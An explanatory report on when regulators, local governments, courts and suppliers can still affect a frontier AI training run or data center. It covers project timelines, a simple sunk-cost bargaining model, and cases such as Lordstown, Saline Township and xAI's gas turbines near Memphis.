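# When outside parties can still change a frontier AI training run or deployment

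## The stages of a frontier AI project and why leverage changes over time

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. To make one, a company needs land, electricity, chips, a great deal of money and several months of training, and it depends on outsiders for most of these. Outside parties are those who don't run the developer but may affect what it does, including regulators, courts, local communities, investors, customers and suppliers. Their leverage is their ability to change the developer's decisions by withholding something it needs or imposing a burden on it. This leverage varies considerably over the life of a project. For example, a county board that can refuse a building site usually has no say three years later over the model that runs there.

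An outside party may stop a project, delay it, move it elsewhere, or let it proceed on conditions. People often confuse these outcomes. A town that rejects a data center may only have moved it to the next county, and a company that postpones a training run under pressure may have wanted the extra time anyway. The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without it, and the latter is always a judgment.

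### From the site to the published weights

The site and its power supply are the slowest part of a project. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that renting a modest amount of compute, the computing power that trains or runs a model, takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a very large one with a power plant to match takes two to three. Construction times vary widely. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, while the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

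At this stage the developer, or a company building for it, decides the site's location, size and power supply. Officials decide on zoning and on permits for building, air and water. They can also declare a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on new applications, permits or construction. A moratorium may not apply to a project that already has a vested right, a legal right to finish under the old rules after the rules change.

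Developers have to order chips and capacity long before they know what they will need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that AI companies must choose their capacity years ahead, and that they cannot serve their customers if they guess low and may go bankrupt if they guess high (Storyboard18, *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*). Developers usually order through compute commitments, which are contracts that bind them to pay for future capacity. Under a take-or-pay term, the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Anthropic would owe about 80 percent of its computing commitments on those terms, according to its leaked draft prospectus, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

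Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. OpenAI trained its 2023 model GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. An Epoch AI researcher estimated in the same article that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 newer chips. Epoch AI also found that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so fast that a developer does better to start later with better ones. Several months is therefore a fair guess for a current run. The developer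 decides the run's size, data and start date, and can change that date. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes a model's behavior and skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. A developer can stop at this stage without touching pretraining. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and continued with smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The Indian Express' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns* provides one well-dated case of how long post-training takes. Meta finished pretraining its Avocado model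 at the end of 2025, began post-training in January and planned to release it in mid-March, about ten weeks later. It then moved the release to May at the earliest because the model trailed its rivals in internal tests.

Before the public gets a model, the developer's own staff and systems often use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The internal versions may have fewer safeguards and more access, including the ability to change company code or launch training runs. OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The length of this stage varies. OpenAI reported spending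 six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4. Some models may never leave this stage. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

Release determines who may use the model and how they access it. Most frontier developers offer a hosted model, which customers use through the developer's or a cloud company's servers, so the developer can still limit or withdraw access. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) the developer publishes for download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the developer permanently gives up that control. Publication takes about as long as an upload. By the measure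 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months in October 2026.

The stages overlap in practice. One data center serves many models, and a company may pretrain one model while it sells another. So a county that blocks a site in 2026 probably won't affect the model in training that year. At most, it will affect how much compute the developer has around 2028.

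### What an outside party needs

An outside party can influence a developer's decision only if it learns of the decision in time, controls something the developer needs or fears, and is willing to use that control. Many outside parties meet only one or two of these conditions.

Outsiders can follow the construction of a data center and study a model after its release, but they see little of training or internal deployment. Epoch AI follows large American sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. It dates the start of work from visible land clearing and assumes about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, unless cooling or power equipment is missing. People living nearby could make similar observations. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its postponed training run, and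 that nobody outside will see the day the run begins. (Its author still believes that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.) Kwon and Casper point out that a released model generates user reports, outside research and press coverage, while an internal one generates none, and regulators mostly learn what the company chooses to disclose.

The risks in Anthropic's prospectus more or less list the outside parties with leverage over the company, since each risk corresponds to someone who could refuse it or charge it more. As NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarizes them, they include dependence on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and on computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom. They also include default on its financing agreements, access to electricity and water, new laws, and political backlash.

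Outside parties that have leverage may not be willing to use it. A supplier that cuts off a developer loses a customer, and an investor who pushes for caution may lower the value of its own shares. Local governments often want the project. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes cities competing in "locational tournaments" for foreign investment, and governments that had moved from obstructing investors to courting them. The paper covers multinational companies in general, but a county that hopes for tax revenue from a data center is in much the same position.

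### Early ignorance and late cost

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the general problem its name in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is plain, people and institutions rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, adds that he did not think it insurmountable. He recommended keeping decisions reversible by moving in small steps, building flexible systems, spreading out the power to decide, and keeping the consequences of mistakes small.

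The historian Thomas P. Hughes had a related idea, technological momentum. He argued that society shapes a technology while it is young. As the technology grows into a large system, with its own organizations, skills, suppliers and dependents, it becomes hard to steer, and society increasingly adapts to it. Hughes meant this as a middle position between the views that technology determines society and that society determines technology.

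Both men were thinking of whole technologies, which mature over decades. The dilemma looks different for a single AI project, which goes from bare land to a released model in perhaps two to four years. Outsiders know something about the next model's dangers from their experience with the last one. But they usually don't know what this particular model can do, and the developer itself learns that only when it trains and tests the model, after it has spent most of the money.

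### A developer's choice in numbers

A small model shows why that spending matters. Let V be the value to the developer of finishing the project, C the cost it can still avoid by stopping, and S the salvage value, meaning what it can recover by stopping now and reusing or selling what it has. The developer goes on while

V − C > S.

Suppose an outside party can impose a penalty P on the developer for finishing the project, such as a fine, a tax or a lost customer. The developer then continues as long as V − C − P > S, so the penalty stops the project only if it is larger than V − C − S.

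Take a project worth 12 billion dollars when finished that costs 10 billion to carry out. All figures are in billions.

| Situation | V | C | S | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent or signed | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 spent, half of it recoverable | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 spent, none of it recoverable | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Nothing spent, 8 owed under take-or-pay | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
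| Nothing spent, 80 percent of that 8 owed under take-or-pay | 12 | 3.6 | 0 | 8.4 |

A regulator that can impose a fine of 3 can stop this project at the start but not later, when finishing costs only 2 more and still brings in 12. The money already spent is not a reason to continue, since the developer has lost it either way.

Signing a take-or-pay contract has the same effect as spending the money. The amount owed drops out of C, because stopping no longer saves it. The fourth row therefore matches the third, even though no chips have arrived and construction hasn't started. Outsiders who judge the developer's commitment by construction progress may underestimate it. If the developer can resell the capacity, the resale price counts as salvage and lowers the figure again.

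A project becomes locked in as the developer spends money on things that are worth little for any other purpose. Each billion spent lowers the remaining cost, C, by one billion and raises the salvage value, S, by r billion, where r is the share the developer could recover. The penalty needed to stop the project therefore rises by 1 − r billion. If r = 0.5, spending 8 billion raises the penalty from 2 billion to 6 billion. If r = 1, the penalty stays at 2 billion however much the developer spends.

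The size of r for an AI project depends on what one is trying to stop. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of a data center at 44 billion dollars per gigawatt of server power, of which 30 billion goes to computing hardware. A developer can move the chips to another site or sell them, though Amodei notes that they lose value as newer ones reach the market. The other 14 billion, for land, buildings, labor, power and cooling equipment, is mostly tied to the site. A developer that halts a single training run keeps its chips and can use them to serve paying customers. While compute is scarce, as Anthropic says it is, the chips will not sit idle for long. The developer loses the computing time already used, less whatever the partly trained model is worth. Halting one run, even late, may well be cheaper for a developer than abandoning a data center.

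Real penalties are also uncertain. If the developer goes by expected cost, a fine of 30 that it has a one-in-five chance of paying counts as 6, which is not quite enough to stop the project in the second row. But a penalty too small to stop a project can still get the developer to accept conditions. The developer should accept any safety measure, filter or audit that costs it less than 3 if doing so removes a credible penalty of 3. Late in a project, getting such conditions is often the realistic aim for a party that can only impose costs.

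Finally, V is the developer's own guess, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to regulators or neighbors. When Meta's Avocado model lagged its competitors, the company's AI leaders discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini instead. An outside party that applies pressure at such a moment may get credit for a decision that was already partly due to market conditions.

### When the developer still needs consent

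An older theory points the other way. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and the countries where they invest. According to Eden and colleagues, the company has the upper hand at first because it can invest in several countries, so the host offers good terms to attract it. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't move the mine elsewhere. The host also grows less dependent on the company's skills, and large profits flowing abroad make the original terms look too generous. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) describes the host's attitude at this stage with a phrase from Vernon's last book, "What have you done for me lately?" The government then asks for more, from higher taxes up to outright seizure.

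An outside party whose approval the project needs gains leverage as the developer spends, whereas the outside party in the table loses it. Both results follow from the same arithmetic. If the project cannot finish without a permit, and the permit's holder demands a payment or concession worth D, the developer agrees as long as V − C − D > S, or D < V − C − S. At the start, that allows a demand of up to 2. After the developer has spent 8, it allows up to 6 if half the money is recoverable and up to 10 if none is. V − C − S is therefore both the most an approval holder can demand and the amount that a party imposing costs must exceed to stop the project. Sunk money and take-or-pay commitments raise this amount, which helps the approval holder and hurts the party imposing costs. An approval holder that wants to stop the project outright can simply refuse approval, without imposing any penalty.

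A developer's alternatives cap what a town can demand. If the developer can finish elsewhere for an extra 1, it will never pay more than 1 for this permit, even if the table allows more. Early on, several sites may do equally well, so a town that refuses tends to lose the project and has to keep its demands modest. Moving costs far more once the building stands.

The historical evidence for Vernon's model is mixed. The model fitted the nationalizations of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s, though even there companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none. The evidence was much weaker outside natural resources. Eden and colleagues cite a study of the car industry in Mexico in which the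 government's position was strongest at entry. The carmakers' bargaining power grew afterwards, when they had ties to local firms and could promise more technology. High-technology manufacturers generally kept the terms they had negotiated, because the host country wanted their next investment too.

An AI data center resembles the mine in its land and power connection, and the car plant in nearly everything else. Its chips can be moved, its skills are hard to copy, and the developer can always offer the prospect of another building. A permit holder's late advantage therefore depends on three things the numbers don't include: whether the law still allows a refusal, whether there is no other site, and whether officials could accept losing the jobs and taxes they have come to rely on by then.

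Developers also anticipate this problem and try to prevent it. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, analyze investment treaties as a way for a host country to give up its power to change the terms later. A vested right similarly limits a local government's power over a building project. Once a developer has one, the government can no longer refuse the site. It can only impose costs, and it faces the higher figures in the table.

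## Local approval of data centers: Lordstown, Ohio, and other places that tried to stop one

A town that wants to keep out a data center usually has to change its rules before the developer gains a vested right to build. In Lordstown, a village of 3,332 people in northeastern Ohio, the developer submitted its plans two weeks before the village banned data centers, but the village still won in court. Other places that acted more confidently lost within weeks.

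### The Lordstown case

Bristolville 25 Developer bought land in Lordstown in February 2025 and planned four three-story data centers in an area zoned for industry. The campus would cost $3.6 billion and cover 1.65 million square feet, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Squabble Over Data Center in Lordstown Goes to Ohio Supreme Court*. It would stand on the site of a former General Motors complex, just south of a campus for Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners.

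In Lordstown, a developer needs an approved site plan before applying for a zoning permit, and construction cannot begin without the permit. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026), the court system's own account of the case, describes the process. The developer first shares its plans with the village engineer and other officials. The two sides then work out the details of utilities, stormwater and safety, and the officials send written comments on anything missing. Finally, the developer submits a final site plan to the planning and zoning commission for approval.

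Bristolville delivered its draft site plan on October 20, 2025, according to WFMJ's *Developer takes fight over Lordstown data center to Ohio Supreme Court*. The next day the village's zoning administrator replied that the review could not start until the council had decided whether to ban data centers. Bristolville asked the office to go ahead, since village law still allowed them. Two weeks later the council adopted the ban. The administrator then sent the plan to the engineer, but the village's lawyer told the company that the ban would probably rule the project out. In January 2026 the council replaced the ban with a six-month moratorium, and the village suspended the review. The council later extended the moratorium to the end of the year.

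By then Bristolville had asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that requires officials to perform a legal duty. It argued that the village had to apply the law in force on the day the company submitted its plan. It cited *Gibson v. Oberlin*, a 1960 case about an apartment building, in which the same court held that an owner secures the right to a permit "upon the filing of the application for the permit." It also cited a 1941 case in which the court ordered a city to grant a permit for a commercial building because the city had rezoned the land by emergency ordinance without following its own procedure.

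The court ruled unanimously for the village on October 20, 2026, exactly a year after Bristolville submitted its plan. It held that the company had misapplied both cases. Bristolville had submitted only a draft site plan, the first step toward a permit application. The village might have had a duty to act if the company had completed every step required to apply, but since it had not, the village did not have to consider the project at all.

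This reasoning gives Ohio villages considerable control over timing. A developer cannot apply until officials have finished reviewing its plans, so officials who know that a ban is coming can delay the review and keep the developer from filing the application that would protect it from the ban. It is less clear whether the court would tolerate a long delay with no ordinance pending.

Mayor Jackie Woodward called the decision a precedent for every Ohio community facing the same situation, according to The Vindicator's *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center* (2026). The village has so far delayed the project by about a year. The moratorium expires at the end of 2026 unless the council extends it again or adopts permanent rules. The original ban exempted data centers already built or under construction, so a neighboring project that had broken ground could continue.

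### When a right to build vests

A developer typically files an application, receives a permit, spends money in reliance on it and then starts construction. States differ on which of these steps gives the developer a vested right to build, and an earlier cutoff leaves a town less time to change its mind.

Many states protect a developer only once it holds a valid permit and, because of that permit, has spent substantial money or begun to build. A developer that spends money before any approval generally does so at its own risk, since no official has promised it anything. Ohio sets the cutoff much earlier, when the developer applies for the permit, but Lordstown shows how much can happen before an application. Filing quickly helps a developer more where a town's review begins with the application.

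North Carolina protects developers in several overlapping ways. State law exempts some projects from moratoriums, and a "permit choice" rule lets an applicant keep the older rules if they change after it applies. Courts there also protect money that a developer spent in good faith relying on an approval. A developer can therefore argue on more than one ground that new restrictions don't apply to its project, though it still has to show what right it holds. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium partly because the suit was inconsistent about the kind of property interest at stake, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge left the developer free to sue again.

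### Chatham County and Hill County

The developer Eco TIP West owns an industrial park of over 400 acres in Chatham County, North Carolina, and wanted to build a 750-megawatt data center there, partly for cryptocurrency mining. In its *Complaint* (2026) against the county, the company says it had spent more than 11 million dollars on the project, though the complaint gives only the developer's side.

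Eco TIP's most useful document was a zoning letter from the county. On October 29, 2025, its lawyer told the county attorney that the project would lose its place in Duke Energy's queue for electricity unless the county confirmed the zoning by 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued an interpretation the same day, and the next day it confirmed that a data center was allowed "by right," meaning without a special permit.

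The county commissioners adopted a 12-month moratorium in February 2026. Eco TIP sued in April, arguing that the moratorium was unlawful and that, even if it were lawful, the project was exempt because the zoning letter counted as a development permit. A state judge rejected the moratorium in September (Beck 2026, Law360).

The moratorium might not have delayed Eco TIP much even if it had survived. It was due to end in February 2027, and Duke Energy expected to have power for the site between 2028 and 2030. Any permanent rules the county wrote in the meantime were probably a larger danger to the company.

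The ruling soon affected Forsyth County, where a commissioner had proposed a six-month moratorium. The county attorney pointed to Chatham and advised the board to consider setting money aside for a lawsuit. The commissioner replied that the measure would cover only new proposals, but the board rejected it 5–2, according to WFAE's *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026). Still, at least 50 municipalities in the state had adopted moratoriums by then.

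Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium on data centers before any judge had ruled. RCM Hill had acquired rights to buy more than 800 acres there and planned a 1,235-megawatt data center, according to the company's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026). On May 12, 2026, the county commissioners voted 3–2 to halt data center construction for up to a year. RCM Hill sued on May 27. In early June, facing a claim for $100 million in damages, the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

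RCM Hill argued that Texas counties have only the powers state law gives them, and that no law lets them impose a moratorium. It also claimed that the county had destroyed the value of the company's purchase rights and owed it compensation. Neither argument depended on having a permit. If the first is right, acting early does not help a Texas county.

The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist that requires developers to submit details of a project's infrastructure, traffic and resource use. Shane Brassell, who heads the county government, still called the moratorium a success and thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground. Writing in The National Law Review, lawyers who advise developers are less sure that the county may require even this, but they warn clients that such a process can slow a project or make it uneconomic without forbidding it.

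In Hood County, Texas, two companies sued, arguing that their data center campuses had automatic approval because officials had missed a 30-day deadline. A judge dismissed the suit after the county argued that the deadline did not cover these filings, according to KERA News' *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*. The developers said they were going ahead, and a local opponent promised to keep fighting their access to water and power.

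### Aurora's last-minute application

On November 23, 2026, the mayor of Aurora, Colorado, announced that Vantage Data Centers had abandoned Trident, a 500-megawatt project on 108 acres near a residential neighborhood. It would have been the largest announced data center in Colorado. The same evening, the city council unanimously adopted a moratorium on new applications until September 30, 2027, or until the city had written new rules, OutFront Magazine reported.

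Vantage had already dropped Trident before the moratorium, so the moratorium itself cannot have stopped the project. The council had rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October. Months of public opposition and the growing chance of a pause may have persuaded Vantage to leave. The mayor credited the residents. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve without knowing Vantage's reasons, but Trident is the clearest case here of a project that a community may have stopped.

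Days later, residents learned that Microsoft had applied, hours before the moratorium took effect, to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet in the same part of the city. Aurora has lost one very large project, but this smaller one will presumably go forward because the moratorium halts the review of new applications. The moratorium also leaves a large undeveloped area in the east of the city open to data centers.

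### Saline Township's settlement

Saline Township, Michigan, population 2,277, is the best test of local leverage over a frontier developer, because the site's intended user is publicly known. Pitcock (2025) confirmed on Oracle's behalf, in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*, that Oracle will operate the data center for OpenAI. The project covers 250 acres of farmland and will use up to 1,383 megawatts.

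The township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land on September 10, 2025. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued two days later. The two sides filed a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, on October 15.

Related Digital had no vested right because it lacked the zoning it needed. But the township had no industrial land, so the company could accuse it of "exclusionary zoning," or unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. The township's lawyer, Fred Lucas, told Planet Detroit (2025) that the settlement was "the lesser of two evils" and that communities in a different position might have more room to resist.

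Under the settlement, Related Digital pays 4 million dollars for farmland preservation, 2 million for community projects and 8 million for fire services. The company first offered 9 million in total and added 5 million after the township asked for more. It may not use water for cooling, exceed 55 decibels or expand the data center. According to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*, the terms the board approved also barred a power plant on the site (such as the gas turbines xAI installed near Memphis), made the company responsible for neighbors' wells if its water use dried them up, and required a bond to restore the land if the data center stood unused for five years.

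The full $14 million is less than 0.1 percent of the $16 billion that Related Digital and Blackstone had raised for the project by April 2026. One resident told Planet Detroit that the sum was "probably a joke for them." The comparison is a little unfair, because the township also expects tax revenue and might have received nothing after losing in court, but it suggests that the township bargained from a weak position.

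Opposition may have caused some trouble with investors. According to Michigan Public (2025), the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that talks with the investment firm Blue Owl had stalled over debt terms and possible delays, but one of the companies involved denied there was a problem. Any problem did not last, as construction was well under way by April. WVPE's *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development” of Saline data center will set example* (2026) gives early 2027 as the opening date for the first part.

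The township tried once more in July 2026. The settlement required it to approve a 12-year, 50 percent tax break for the project, whose estimated value had since risen from $4.8 billion to about $43 billion. The board voted 5–0 to limit the break to the original amount. It reversed itself three days later, after its attorney, David Landry, warned that under the judgment the township "shall approve it." He added that a delay could make the township liable for the developers' losses on labor, materials and construction contracts, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Hears Legal Threat, Relents to Oracle's Ask for Maximum Tax Break*.

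Contrary to the theory of the obsolescing bargain, Saline did not gain leverage as the building went up. The settlement had already fixed the terms, and the money at stake in the construction made it riskier for the township to interfere.

| Place | What the developer had | What officials did | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lordstown | A draft site plan | Ban, then moratorium | Upheld in court; project on hold for over a year |
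| Chatham County | A zoning letter and 11 million dollars spent | 12-month moratorium | Judge rejected it after seven months |
| Hill County | Rights to buy land | Moratorium of up to a year | County repealed it after about three weeks |
| Aurora | Vantage: a proposal; Microsoft: a filed application | Moratorium until September 2027 | Vantage withdrew; Microsoft filed in time |
| Saline Township | Land without the right zoning | Refused to rezone | Settled after five weeks; under construction |

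### How much opposition there is

Local resistance grew quickly in 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county with a moratorium, though most of these were pauses for writing rules and few were outright bans. In July, New York became the first state to impose its own pause when Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 suspended state permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more. The projects in Chatham County, Hill County, Aurora and Saline Township would each have drawn at least ten times that much.

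The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs. It counted 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The number of active opposition groups it tracks rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. Press reports put the value of disrupted projects in its next quarterly count at $68 billion.

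Jefferson Public Radio writes that towns "stopped" $130 billion of construction, but the figure includes delayed projects as well as canceled ones. In Stokes County, North Carolina, for example, commissioners voided a rezoning because they had not given residents proper notice, and the developer plans to apply again, according to WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit* (2026). A tracker could reasonably count that as a disrupted project, even though it may delay the developer by only a few months.

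The dollar values are also unreliable. Estimates for the Saline site have ranged from $4.8 billion to $43 billion, partly because some include the chips and others don't. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, $130 billion of projects could amount to about 3 gigawatts if the values include the chips, or about 9 if they don't.

Voters have been even more hostile than officials. As of the day after the November 3 election, Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, had counted 47 local votes on data centers in 2026, 46 of which favored tighter controls. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a week later Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centers, although it had no applications for any. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these results do not mean that nearly every American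 town would vote the same way. They are consistent, though, with a Gallup poll that found 71 percent of Americans oppose having a data center in their own neighborhood.

### From a blocked site to a training run

A local refusal can change a frontier training run only if a frontier developer planned to use the site for training as well as for serving customers. The developer must also have no good substitute for the site and be short of compute when the lost capacity would have become available.

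Most of the cases fail one of the first tests on this list. Eco TIP is a land development company. Its lawyer referred to an unnamed purchaser, and part of its project was for cryptocurrency. RCM Hill held options on land. Lordstown's developer described its project as an AI data center, but that term could cover anything from a training cluster to servers for office software. Saline is the only one of the five places where a frontier developer had publicly committed to the disputed project, which is now being built. Even there, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the groundbreaking mainly about uses for the finished models, such as tutoring students and running small businesses.

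There seems to be no public count of how many blocked projects were meant for frontier training, or of how many moved elsewhere. Developers often use nondisclosure agreements, and many look for a tenant only after they have land and power. The share meant for training is probably small, since data centers also store files, run ordinary cloud services and run AI models that answer users' questions. Some of the blocked projects were also very small. Hundreds of people cheered the defeat of one in New Brunswick, New Jersey, that would have covered 27,000 square feet, less than 2 percent of the space planned in Lordstown.

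If Saline Township had won, OpenAI would probably have put the computers somewhere else, perhaps a year later and at greater expense, since it had already announced six other American sites. The delay could have left it with less compute in 2027 and 2028, but it would be hard to name a particular model that it could not have trained.

Widespread refusal could have a larger effect than refusal by any single town. A developer turned away by one county can try the next, but this gets harder as hundreds of places adopt moratoriums and a state as large as New York suspends permits. Developers would then pay more for sites and wait longer for capacity. This would affect all of them, especially those that had not yet secured land, largely regardless of how dangerous their models were.

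### Whether conditions last longer than refusals

Saline Township's refusal lasted five weeks and Hill County's about three. The conditions that replaced them are still in place. According to Planet Detroit, a judge in February 2026 denied a Saline resident's motion to intervene in the settlement, which would have been the way to reopen it. Lordstown's refusal, by contrast, has survived for over a year and has the backing of Ohio's highest court. A town may do better by refusing if it has sound legal authority and the applicant is at an early stage. Otherwise, it may get more from a settlement, provided it asks for everything it wants at the start.

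This kind of bargain suits water, noise and money, because a township can measure them and a court can enforce the terms. Electricity is harder to bargain over. When Durham County, North Carolina, adopted its moratorium in August 2026, Commissioner Larissa Williamson doubted that the county could enforce a limit on a data center's power use. WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) quotes her as saying "we have no enforcement powers over the electrical usage."

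States have more authority over electricity. Michigan law forbids utilities from passing the cost of generating a data center's electricity on to other customers. State regulators approved the power contracts for Saline in December 2025. According to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026), Attorney General Dana Nessel has challenged the contracts, arguing that the utility redacted them so heavily that the public cannot tell whether other customers are protected. The companies kept building during the case.

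## Building before the permit: xAI's gas turbines near Memphis

Lordstown's developer could not build without a permit, so the village could stop the project by delaying the paperwork. Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, ran gas turbines without air permits at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, while residents and regulators argued over whether it needed them. The dispute eventually reached a federal court.

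The turbines power Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, data centers that xAI built for its Grok models. The company trains Grok at Colossus 2, and the grid could not supply enough electricity there on its schedule, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Waiting would have been expensive. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data center can earn 10 to 12 million dollars a year per megawatt. At that rate, a year's delay to 100 megawatts costs at least a billion dollars. (SpaceX, also run by Musk, bought xAI in early 2026.)

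### Colossus 1

xAI began running turbines at Colossus 1, in Memphis, in 2024 without first applying for a permit. Officials said an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway. A firm it hired to fly over the site counted up to 35 turbines, while xAI had applied to run 15, according to NewsOne's *NAACP Says It Will Sue Elon Musk's AI Company*. The NAACP, the American civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue. xAI said that it was complying with all applicable laws, and pointed to the jobs and local taxes it had brought to the city.

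In July 2025, after xAI had run the turbines for about a year, the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them, which required equipment to cut their emissions. xAI removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The threat of a lawsuit may have sped this up, but it didn't prompt the permit application, which the county was already considering.

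### Southaven

That same month, an xAI subsidiary bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from Colossus 2. On July 25 xAI told the state's environmental agency that it planned to install turbines there. Four days later the agency answered in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile," because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary," because each would leave within 12 months. The first three turbines were on site by August 1.

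| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Basis for the figures | The legal dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | Emails from xAI's consultant to the state | State has just declared them exempt |
| November 2025 | 18 (400.5 megawatts) | Same emails | No case yet |
| December 2025 | 27 (at least 495 megawatts) | Same emails | No case yet |
| April 2026 | 33 | NAACP's allegation, from aerial photographs | NAACP sues |
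| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings | Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the case |
| July 2026 | 69 (about 1,775 megawatts) | State regulators' count; capacity from Gaffney | No ruling yet |

The early figures come from emails attached to the NAACP's complaint. The later ones came out slowly. In mid-July, Stanciuc (2026) reported on regulators' emails that showed 59 turbines (*xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). The count reached 69 before the end of the month.

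xAI had also applied in August 2025 for a permit to build a permanent plant on the same land. The state granted it in March 2026, for 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. A comparison of the two fleets shows what a permit can achieve. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the 27 temporary turbines could emit 1,733 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, while the area's next largest industrial source emitted 743. The company's own modeling put the permanent plant at about 425 tons. If both figures are right, the permanent plant would emit about a tenth as much per megawatt.

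In a new rule on gas turbines in January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, which generally need permits. This undercut Mississippi's position. Until then, xAI could fairly argue that it had asked the responsible regulator and received a written answer. That defense is weaker for the 42 turbines xAI added afterwards.

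### How a citizen suit works

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue a polluter when the government does not. For most violations, they must first give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the EPA. If the state or the EPA files its own case and pursues it diligently, the private parties cannot bring theirs. A claim that someone built a major source of pollution without the required permit needs no notice. Plaintiffs must also show that the pollution harms them or their members, and the NAACP named members who live within a mile of the turbines. It gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14.

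A court can order the polluter to comply, which may mean shutting the turbines down until they have permits and pollution controls. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. Nearly all of that money goes to the United States Treasury, and none compensates the neighbors. (Southaven residents have sued separately over the noise.)

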